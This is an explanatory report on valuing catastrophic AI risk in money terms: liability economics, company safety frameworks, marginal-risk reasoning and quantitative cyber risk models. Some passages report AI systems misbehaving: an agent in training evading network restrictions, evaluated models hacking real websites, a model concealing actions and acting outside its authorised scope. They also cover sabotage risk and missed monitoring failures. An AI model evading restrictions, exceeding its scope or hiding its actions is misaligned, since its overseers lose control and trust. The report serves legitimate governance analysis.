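# How AI companies value catastrophic risk internally, and whether the values can guide deployment, board and acquisition decisions

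## What it means to put an internal value on catastrophic harm

An internal value for catastrophic harm is the amount of money a company assigns, in its own decisions, to the chance that its product will cause a very large loss to other people. The company uses this value whether or not any law would make it pay. For a developer of artificial intelligence (AI), the decision is usually whether to release a new model now, later, with stronger safeguards, or not at all. No AI company appears to have published such a value, so a worked example has to use invented numbers.

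Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion has a new model ready. Selling it this quarter instead of next would earn an extra $4 billion. The company's risk staff believe that three more months of work on safeguards would remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster in which somebody misuses the model and outsiders lose $5 trillion. The extra $4 billion is close to certain, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 the disaster will not happen and the early release will look like good business afterwards. The decision therefore depends on how large a loss the company assigns to the disaster.

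### The terms

The $5 trillion is an externality: a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the activity. A chemical plant that fouls a town's drinking water imposes one. Ordinary investment arithmetic leaves externalities out, even when it adjusts for risk. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use this formula for the risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an AI investment:

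RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

Here E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns around that average, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that spread. Tomei and colleagues point out that E(X) covers only private returns unless someone explicitly adds the externalities. The same is true of the risk penalty, so a very cautious company, with a high λ, is cautious about its own money. A loss that falls entirely on outsiders changes neither term.

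To add that loss, the company needs its expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome times its size, summed over all outcomes. In the release example this is 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion. A further 1% chance of a $20 billion incident would add $200 million. The $5 billion is an average over many imagined releases, so it can be compared with the $4 billion even though no single release would cause a loss of exactly $5 billion.

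A shadow price is a money value that a company uses in its own decisions for something it is not charged for. A release committee uses one if it enters $5 billion on the cost side of its spreadsheet without anyone billing the company for that amount. An internal fee is a shadow price that the company charges to a business unit's budget. In this example, the finance department would take the $5 billion from the product division, and the division's managers would have to explain the shortfall. Some companies already price their carbon emissions in one of these ways. An internal fee is harder to overlook than a line in a spreadsheet because it leaves the division with less money.

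A risk threshold, by contrast, is a level of risk that a company says it will not exceed without specified safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable".

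AI companies have mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do, using capability as a proxy for risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. Meeting the threshold obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, but the threshold does not include a figure for how much they are worth. The safeguards also take computing resources, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

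If a company puts a price on catastrophic harm, it can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm the precaution averts. It can also count the risk that remains below a threshold, which a pure threshold rule ignores. But with a price alone, a large enough profit can outweigh almost any risk, and some people will think that a good reason to keep a threshold as well.

### The judgment-proof problem

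If the company in the example counts the full $5 billion, it waits, because $5 billion is more than $4 billion. If it counts only its own exposure, it releases. It cannot lose more than it is worth, so the disaster would cost it at most $1.4 trillion, and 0.1% of that is $1.4 billion, which is less than $4 billion.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis. In it, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. Even a wealthy party is judgment-proof if the harm it could cause exceeds its means to pay, as a $5 trillion harm would for a company worth $1.4 trillion.

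Suppose B is the extra profit, p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss and y is what the company is worth. A company that expected to pay for all the damage would release when B is greater than p·L. A company that can lose only y would release when B is greater than p·y. Both would release when p is below 0.08% and wait when it is above about 0.29%, but between those values only the second would release. In effect, the second company counts y/L of each dollar of expected harm, which here is 28 cents. If the possible loss were $50 trillion, it would count less than 3 cents. Its incentive to wait therefore weakens relative to the harm as the harm grows.

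Shavell separated the decision to engage in a risky activity from the decision about how much care to take, and a shortage of assets distorts both. Let x be spending on safeguards and p(x) the remaining probability of disaster. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)·L, where L is the full harm, which means spending until the last dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar. A company with limited assets instead minimises x + p(x)·y, where y is its own exposure. Suppose a release starts with a 0.2% risk and each $1 billion of safeguards halves it. The best level of spending is then about $2.8 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.03%. The asset-limited company spends a little under $1 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.10%, about three and a half times as high.

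These figures assume strict liability, under which a company owes damages whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it owes damages only if it took less than due care. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that meets the standard escapes liability altogether, which gives it an extra incentive to take the last step up to the standard. That incentive may still be too weak. If a court set due care at the best level, meeting the standard would cost the example company $2.8 billion, while falling short would cost about $2.4 billion (a little under $1 billion for safeguards and $1.4 billion in expected losses), so the company would fall short. On these numbers, meeting the standard is cheaper only for a company worth at least about $1.84 trillion.

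Shavell treated care as effort, which leaves the injurer's assets intact, but money spent on safeguards is no longer available to pay victims. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this modelling choice also affects how the two rules compare. For a company worth $1.4 trillion that spends one or two billion dollars on safeguards, accounting for the spending makes only a slight difference.

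A more serious objection is that Shavell's model assumes the injurer cares only about his own wealth. A disaster could also harm the people who run an AI company, and some of them presumably care about strangers. This weakens the prediction, though it is hard to say by how much. A loss of $5 trillion spread evenly over the world's population is roughly $600 per person, which is unlikely to matter much to an executive whose shares depend on the launch. The executive would have a stronger reason to avoid a disaster that killed everyone, but one person's wish to survive still counts for far less than the lives of everybody else.

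The law can address the problem by requiring companies to hold minimum assets or carry liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that both requirements can improve decisions but may also exclude some parties with few assets whose activity would be worthwhile. A company can also address the problem itself by setting an internal value, which means using L where its own finances would lead it to use y. In the release example, this substitution costs shareholders $2.6 billion on average, which is the $4 billion of forgone profit less the $1.4 billion of exposure avoided. Because the substitution brings no financial reward, a company that makes it must have some other reason, such as a legal duty or a stated mission, and outsiders have grounds to ask whether that reason will still hold when the launch date is near.

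### Three different losses

People who discuss the cost of an AI disaster often conflate the loss to the company, the loss to society and the amount a court would award. Koessler and colleagues make part of this distinction by separating business risks (financial, legal and reputational) from societal risks such as deaths and economic damage. The three figures can differ enormously, in either direction.

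If a chatbot insults its users and the scandal drives a tenth of them to a competitor, the company may lose billions. Society loses very little, since the competitor gains most of what the company lost, and a court may award nothing. In the $5 trillion disaster, a court applying a negligence rule would award nothing if the company had taken every precaution the law required, even though society would be $5 trillion worse off. If the company had been careless, the court might award the full $5 trillion, but the victims would collect at most $1.4 trillion.

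An internal value has to start from the loss to society. The other two figures are poor substitutes for it, and adding them to it would count the same loss twice, because damages only move the loss from victims to shareholders. The award is an especially weak guide for the worst outcomes. It depends on proof of fault and causation, and a disaster that stopped the courts from sitting would produce no award.

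The negligence rule leaves another gap even when a company has enough assets to pay for any harm it causes. A company that spends the ideal $2.8 billion on safeguards still leaves a 0.03% risk, or about $1.4 billion in expected harm, and pays for none of that harm. Shavell noted that careful injurers therefore engage in risky activities too often. If a release would bring in $3.5 billion before the cost of safeguards, the company gains $0.7 billion, but society as a whole loses about as much once the expected harm is counted.

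### How large a catastrophe is

Law and company policy draw the line for "catastrophe" in very different places. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, obliges large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to either of two results from a single incident: death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The model must also have done one of the following:

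- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes lawful federal government activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

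OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher bar. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. This definition may change. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it explained Astra's rating.

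OpenAI also uses the lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident. OpenAI acknowledges there that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Their dollar thresholds differ by a factor of hundreds, and they also count different kinds of damage. A month of lost output across an economy is plainly economic damage, but it is less clearly damage to property.

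Both definitions set a minimum level of harm but don't assign a value to harm above it. Under California's definition, a $2 billion incident and a $5 trillion one get the same label, although the second is 2,500 times as large. Harm below the minimum also matters. A 10% chance of a $900 million loss has an expected harm of $90 million, compared with $50 million for a 0.001% chance of the $5 trillion disaster. Yet the $900 million loss falls outside both definitions, so a company that valued only what its policies call catastrophic would leave it out.

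### Two questions

An internal value's usefulness depends first on whether the company can estimate it accurately enough to make a decision. In the release example, the company should wait if the probability is above 0.08% and release if it is below. Staff who cannot tell 0.05% from 0.2% therefore cannot make that choice, however carefully they have valued the loss. Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable, and recommended that companies let these estimates inform decisions but not determine them.

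People outside the company also can't easily tell whether it used the value. Koessler and colleagues warned that risk thresholds may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and an internal value creates the same incentive. A team that wants to launch only needs to lower its estimate of the probability from 0.1% to 0.07%, and an outsider could not easily show that the lower figure was wrong. The public sees only the launch, and a company that counted the whole $5 trillion and honestly put the risk at 0.05% would release the model on the same day as a company that counted none of it.

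## How AI companies weigh catastrophic risk today

Most large AI developers now publish a policy on catastrophic risk, and a few also publish their reasoning about particular models. These documents mostly use capability thresholds, lists of safeguards, and verbal ratings such as "low" rather than putting a money value on the risk.

### Anthropic's thresholds and who applies them

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, probably publishes the most detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised on 8 July, lists four kinds of AI system that call for stronger safeguards:

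- systems that significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons;
- systems that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of that kind, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse;
- systems with enough autonomy, and enough access to sensitive assets, that they could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe;
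- systems that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

The few numbers in these thresholds measure capability. Anthropic will treat the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It will also do so if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Neither condition includes an estimate of a disaster's likelihood or cost.

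Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that risk is acceptable. For new weapons, a developer should be able to argue strongly that hostile users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using its products or by stealing the model. Anthropic does not say how large an increase would be significant. It presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry that it cannot promise to meet alone, and it commits to less in its own plans. For new weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt protections that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to get round, but it commits only to safeguards at least as strong as its present ones, applied to a wider set of uses.

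Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when an argument about other developers' risk plays a major role in the decision.

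### Ratings in words

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models as a group. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk", but the first gives its conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated both sabotage by the company's models and help with known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Help with new chemical or biological weapons got the worst rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

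Anthropic concluded from these ratings that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". It listed as benefits discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used over 28 days, safety techniques that other developers could copy, and advice to policymakers. The costs and benefits have no common unit, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic's work passed narrowly or what result would have failed the test.

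Counting benefits raises a further problem, because Anthropic argues that it can do most of these good things only while it remains among the leading developers. If that is right, any precaution that would make the company lose its position also counts as a loss to society, so the test becomes easier to pass when caution would hurt the company. Anthropic says that it would not keep its position regardless of the consequences. It also expects the argument from benefits to matter more if risks rise. In that case, it would have to rely on a test without units much more than it did in February.

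The evidence behind a phrase can be thin. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered, had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic based its rating mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, as METR noted in its updated review. These employees use the model every day and may well judge it correctly. But a survey about whether a model could do a junior researcher's job does not give a probability of catastrophe, and the respondents worked for the company that wanted to use the model.

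Anthropic's second Risk Report appeared on 14 August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model acts on aims its developer would reject. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, set out the reasoning behind the rating. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards do not prevent, which amounts to this formula:

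risk = Σ p · h · u

Here p is the probability that a given type of misalignment exists, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The sum runs over three types: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up in most situations, and unknown misalignment that shows up only in some. If the last type had a probability of 1%, an expected harm of $500 billion and an unprevented share of 20%, it would add $1 billion to the total. These numbers are invented, but estimates of p, h and u for each type are enough to calculate a money value.

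Anthropic rates the risk in words rather than numbers. It calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and unknown, widespread misalignment "very unlikely", and considers it "somewhat likely" that harm from such misalignment would be mitigated. Based on these judgements, it first rated the risk "very low", then raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain of them. Reduced certainty is a sensible reason to raise a rating, but the size of the increase is unknown.

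thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition and doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The doubt is strongest for u. He points out that Anthropic had overlooked 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation had unintended access to the internet, including three in which it hacked real websites. The company found them only in a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI. An estimate of how often monitoring catches misbehaviour has to allow for failures of the monitoring that nobody has noticed yet.

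The August report also disclosed a failure of this kind in the protections against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, so the added danger may have been slight. But Anthropic issued its February rating for known weapons during that period, and listed these filters first among its protections.

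### Rules at the other developers

OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework. The framework covers three areas of capability, which OpenAI calls "Tracked Categories". A model that reaches a threshold in one of them needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice, but the phrase still doesn't specify an acceptable probability of such harm.

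The same update loosened OpenAI's earlier rule against releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, after the change, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares several developers' rules as they stood in October 2025. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September but kept a provision for adjusting a model's security if publicly available models with weaker security have similar capabilities.

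Meta includes the comparison with other models in its threshold. It classes a model as "critical" only if some threat scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this means two companies could each release a model sufficient for the same attack and neither model would be critical, since the attacker could have used the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test. They also noted that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below the critical level. Elon Musk's xAI had also published a framework, but they did not count it among the developers that refer to competitors' models.

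### What the frameworks say about tolerable risk

These rules specify when staff should add safeguards, whereas a risk tolerance would limit the risk that remains afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) looked for risk tolerances in the frameworks of twelve developers. It defined a risk tolerance as the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. An example would be a yearly chance of at most 1 in 10,000 of an incident that costs $1 trillion. That would cap the expected harm from such incidents at $100 million a year, but a manager could not tell from it how much to spend on reducing the risk further.

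The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%; the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion. It would score 51% overall and 75% on governance, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, the category that covers risk tolerance. Developers could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they had very little to copy on risk tolerance.

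The researchers give two reasons for wanting an explicit risk tolerance. A company without one still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that level. A written figure also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standard. One objection is that AI risk management is young, so a precise figure might be spurious. The researchers also say that low scores may be natural at this stage.

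The scores also have limits. The researchers, most of whom work at the organisation SaferAI, took their benchmark from a framework that three of them had helped write. They scored whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether staff follow it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34%. The new version includes more on reporting and review, but its standard for acceptable risk is still an argument without a number.

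The study found that most developers left it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it, and that only Anthropic documented a post similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. Even a carefully estimated price on harm would have little effect at a company where no particular person has to act on it.

Laws are beginning to require AI developers to state their standards for risk. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risk, and developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that includes criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, though these need not be expressed in money. In California, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count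 as a violation. Vague wording in a framework makes a violation harder to prove, and even the maximum fine would be tiny compared with the $4 billion that an early release earned in the earlier example.

### Marginal risk

Several of these rules depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond a stated baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI models, the models available in 2023, or the company's own previous model. These comparisons are often sensible and are easier than estimating total risk, but using a competitor's model as the baseline is disputed. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit references to this practice at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

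One argument for the practice is that an attacker needs only one model. If a dangerous model is already available with weak safeguards, strong safeguards on a second one may cost a great deal and protect almost nobody. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

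Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 text allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has committed to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

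Part of the objection is practical, because before a company relaxes its safeguards, it has to establish that a rival's model is equally capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise total risk. Developers struggle to assess their own models, and they know less about their rivals'. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A rival's public claims may also exaggerate what its model can do, which would make the existing risk look greater than it is.

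Even if companies had perfect information, the reasoning would fail for some harms. The harm from bad medical advice and damage to users' mental health grows with the number of users, so a second careless company harms more people. Attackers may also combine two models with different strengths.

A deeper problem is that each company can treat the risk from the others' models as its baseline. Suppose that five companies sell similar models and that there is a 1% chance this year of a serious attempt at an attack that would cost $1 trillion. The attack succeeds if at least one of the models helps. Each model has a 50% chance of helping if its safeguards are weak and a 5% chance if they are strong. If these chances are independent, the expected harm is as follows.

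| Companies with strong safeguards | Chance that at least one model helps | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | $9.7 billion |
| One | 94.1% | $9.4 billion |
| All five | 22.6% | $2.3 billion |

A company that strengthens its safeguards alone prevents about $0.3 billion of expected harm. If that costs $0.5 billion, the cost exceeds the benefit in its marginal analysis, and the same is true for the other four companies. Together, the five could have spent $2.5 billion to prevent $7.4 billion of expected harm. Their separate analyses count only $1.4 billion of that benefit and omit the remaining $6 billion.

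This failure differs from the judgment-proof problem, in which a company counts its own exposure instead of the harm to outsiders. Here, each of the five companies has counted the full $1 trillion loss. An internal value that covers only marginal harm would therefore leave the problem in place, even if a company applied it conscientiously.

Safety standards may also slip over time. Williams and colleagues say this could happen suddenly, if one defector prompts many companies to lower their safeguards at once, or slowly, if each small increase in risk looks acceptable and becomes part of the next baseline. They remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had caused more deaths.

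Both OpenAI and Anthropic have limited their use of the marginal-risk argument. OpenAI says that it would announce any adjustment made on these grounds and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That rules out a race to have the weakest safeguards, but every other company could still settle for safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful one. Anthropic estimates both marginal risk and the risk the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like its own. In the example, a company with weak safeguards would have to report the $9.7 billion in the first row of the table, which includes risk that the marginal figure leaves out. The company would not have to act on that figure, but Anthropic's policy requires more signatures for a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

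### Models and training runs held back in 2026

Companies held back models in 2026, presumably at some cost. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of offering it to all customers. The model was a large advance, several release cycles beyond Opus 4.6 by thezvi's estimate. In a risk assessment from around that time, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively concealed something. Anthropic did not think this significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions, and it rated the overall risk "very low", though higher than before. The company appears to have published neither the expected harm of a general release nor the revenue it gave up.

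In August, Anthropic disclosed that it was using a still stronger model, "Model 2", only internally and did not plan to release it. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it but does little to reduce the risk of sabotage inside the company, which comes from the developer's own use.

OpenAI's pauses followed evidence about cyberattacks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, which it had concluded the night before. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

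A broader pause came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in a training run evaded network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. The public did not learn what a week of delay cost or how much OpenAI expected the new safeguards to reduce the risk.

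Even less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a newspaper report of 28 September that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI evidently judged the delay worth its cost. But neither the forgone revenue nor the reduction in risk is on record, so outsiders cannot calculate the price on harm implied by any of these decisions.

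### Money figures in company documents

No AI company appears to have published a money value for catastrophic harm from its own models. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, whose policy and February Risk Report seem to contain no such figure. For the other developers, the only evidence is that no figure has been found, and any of them might use one privately.

Anthropic has come close to putting a monetary value on catastrophic risk. In a note to the February report, it says that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected harm when choosing which threats to prioritise, and at other times reasons informally. It also says that if sabotage by AI models made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that from the catastrophe risks themselves. Converting that ratio into money would require the probability of a catastrophe and the size of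 the loss, and Anthropic gives neither.

The dollar figures Anthropic does publish concern other things. It pays up to $45,000 to anyone who finds a new, general way around its protections against biological misuse, which is a price for information about a safeguard. It also quotes estimates of the damage from COVID-19 to show how large a biological disaster could be. One estimate of the total harm to the United States is $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion. Estimates of lost world output run from nearly $8.5 trillion over 2020–21 to $28 trillion over 2020–25. Much of that gap comes from the different periods, but another estimate for 2020–21 is $11 trillion. Anthropic adds that the share of such a loss to attribute to AI would depend on the case.

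The ratings are the larger source of uncertainty. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would do $16 trillion of damage and a company rates the risk "very low". If the phrase means 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1.6 billion. If it means 1 in a million, the expected harm is $16 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth its cost in the first case but not in the second.

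## Estimating how likely and how large the harm is

A company needs a numerical estimate of risk before it can set an internal value, because it cannot multiply "very low" by a loss. Engineers in older industries such as nuclear power get such estimates from a risk model, which splits the question of how likely and how bad a disaster would be into several easier ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach into a six-step method for AI.

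### From a scenario to a number

Nobody can model every possible misuse, so the analyst starts by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) chose nine, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a powerful state. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give the attacker a noticeable advantage, so adding up the risk from the nine would miss many kinds of attack. This selection also helps explain why they found that current AI raised the risk in seven of them.

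The second step is to break the scenario into parts that somebody can estimate:

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

An attack usually has several stages and the attacker has to get through all of them, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each stage. The cyber study took its stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use.

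Suppose 1,000 gangs each try 20 times a year to hold a small company's data to ransom. Each attempt has a 40% chance of getting into the network, then a 50% chance of succeeding at each of three further stages: spreading through the network, copying the data and locking the owner out. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of success. If each success costs the victim $2 million, the 20,000 attempts cause $2 billion of harm a year.

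The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the harm without useful help from AI. For cybercrime, the researchers could draw on police figures, case studies and security companies' reports, mostly from before criminals used AI widely.

The fourth step is to choose tests that indicate how much a model could help. The cyber study used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. Neither test covers skills such as deceiving an employee over the phone, so the researchers had to extrapolate.

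In the fifth step, experts estimate how each part of the formula would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They repeat this for a range of difficulties, which gives the company a table where it can look up the estimates for a new model's score without consulting the experts again. But the table can go out of date quickly. The best model in the December 2025 study solved about 60% of Cybench. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, too close to the maximum to distinguish between stronger models.

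Suppose the experts conclude that a new model would raise the chance of getting in from 40% to 48% and the number of attempts by 10%. The overall chance of success would then be 6%, and 22,000 attempts a year would cause $2.64 billion of expected harm, $640 million more than without the model. This assumes, as the cyber study does, that attackers can use all of the model's capabilities. A company with working safeguards would count only the share of the added harm that the safeguards fail to prevent.

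The last step combines the estimates by simulation. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range, and a computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges and multiplies them. Multiplying only the best guesses usually underestimates the average. For example, three independent inputs might each have a 90% range from about a third of the middle value to about three times it. If they follow a lognormal distribution (skewed, with a long upper tail), the 90% range for their product runs from about one-seventh of its middle value to seven times it. The product's average is about twice its middle value, so a company that multiplied the middle values would set its internal value at about half of what it should be.

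### Changing one input tenfold

It can be hard to tell from a simulation which guess affects the result most. A simpler check is to change one input at a time. The table shows this for two inputs in the ransomware example.

| Change to the example | Attempts with the model | Loss per success | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,000 | $2 million | $640 million |
| Ten times as many extra attempts | 40,000 | $2 million | $2.8 billion |
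| A tenth as many extra attempts | 20,200 | $2 million | $424 million |
| Ten times the loss per success | 22,000 | $20 million | $6.4 billion |
| A tenth of the loss per success | 22,000 | $200,000 | $64 million |

If the experts have greatly overestimated the extra attempts, the result falls by only a third, because the higher success rate adds $400 million by itself. The result is proportional to the loss per success. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and prevents three-quarters of the added harm would be worth buying in every row except the last.

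A loss of $200,000 per success, as in the last row, would also cut the baseline to $200 million a year. The company should be able to check whether that is plausible using records of past attacks, but it can't have records of extra attempts that a model has yet to cause.

### A published cyber model

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to cybercrime worldwide. Its baseline is $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The baseline comes from a separate study that combined British and American victim surveys with figures for security spending. The paper treats the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

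They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. They then estimated the effect of letting anyone use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April. Four of the ten rows show how the inputs vary:

| Kind of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Success rate without AI | Loss per success | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm per year |
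|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Fraud by business email | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large organisations | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $7 million |

The ten rows add up to $67.9 billion a year, or between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion as the baseline varies across its interval. The true uncertainty is wider because that range holds the other inputs fixed. Anterola and colleagues chose those inputs themselves, as illustrations, without consulting a panel of experts or running a simulation.

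The same work gives two very different values for one of those inputs, the success rate for ransomware. The 60% figure comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten runs. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage, taken mostly from the earlier cyber study, gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues point out this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it. Using the lower figure would reduce the total by a fairly small amount, to about $52 billion, because 73% of the added harm comes from unsophisticated crime such as phishing.

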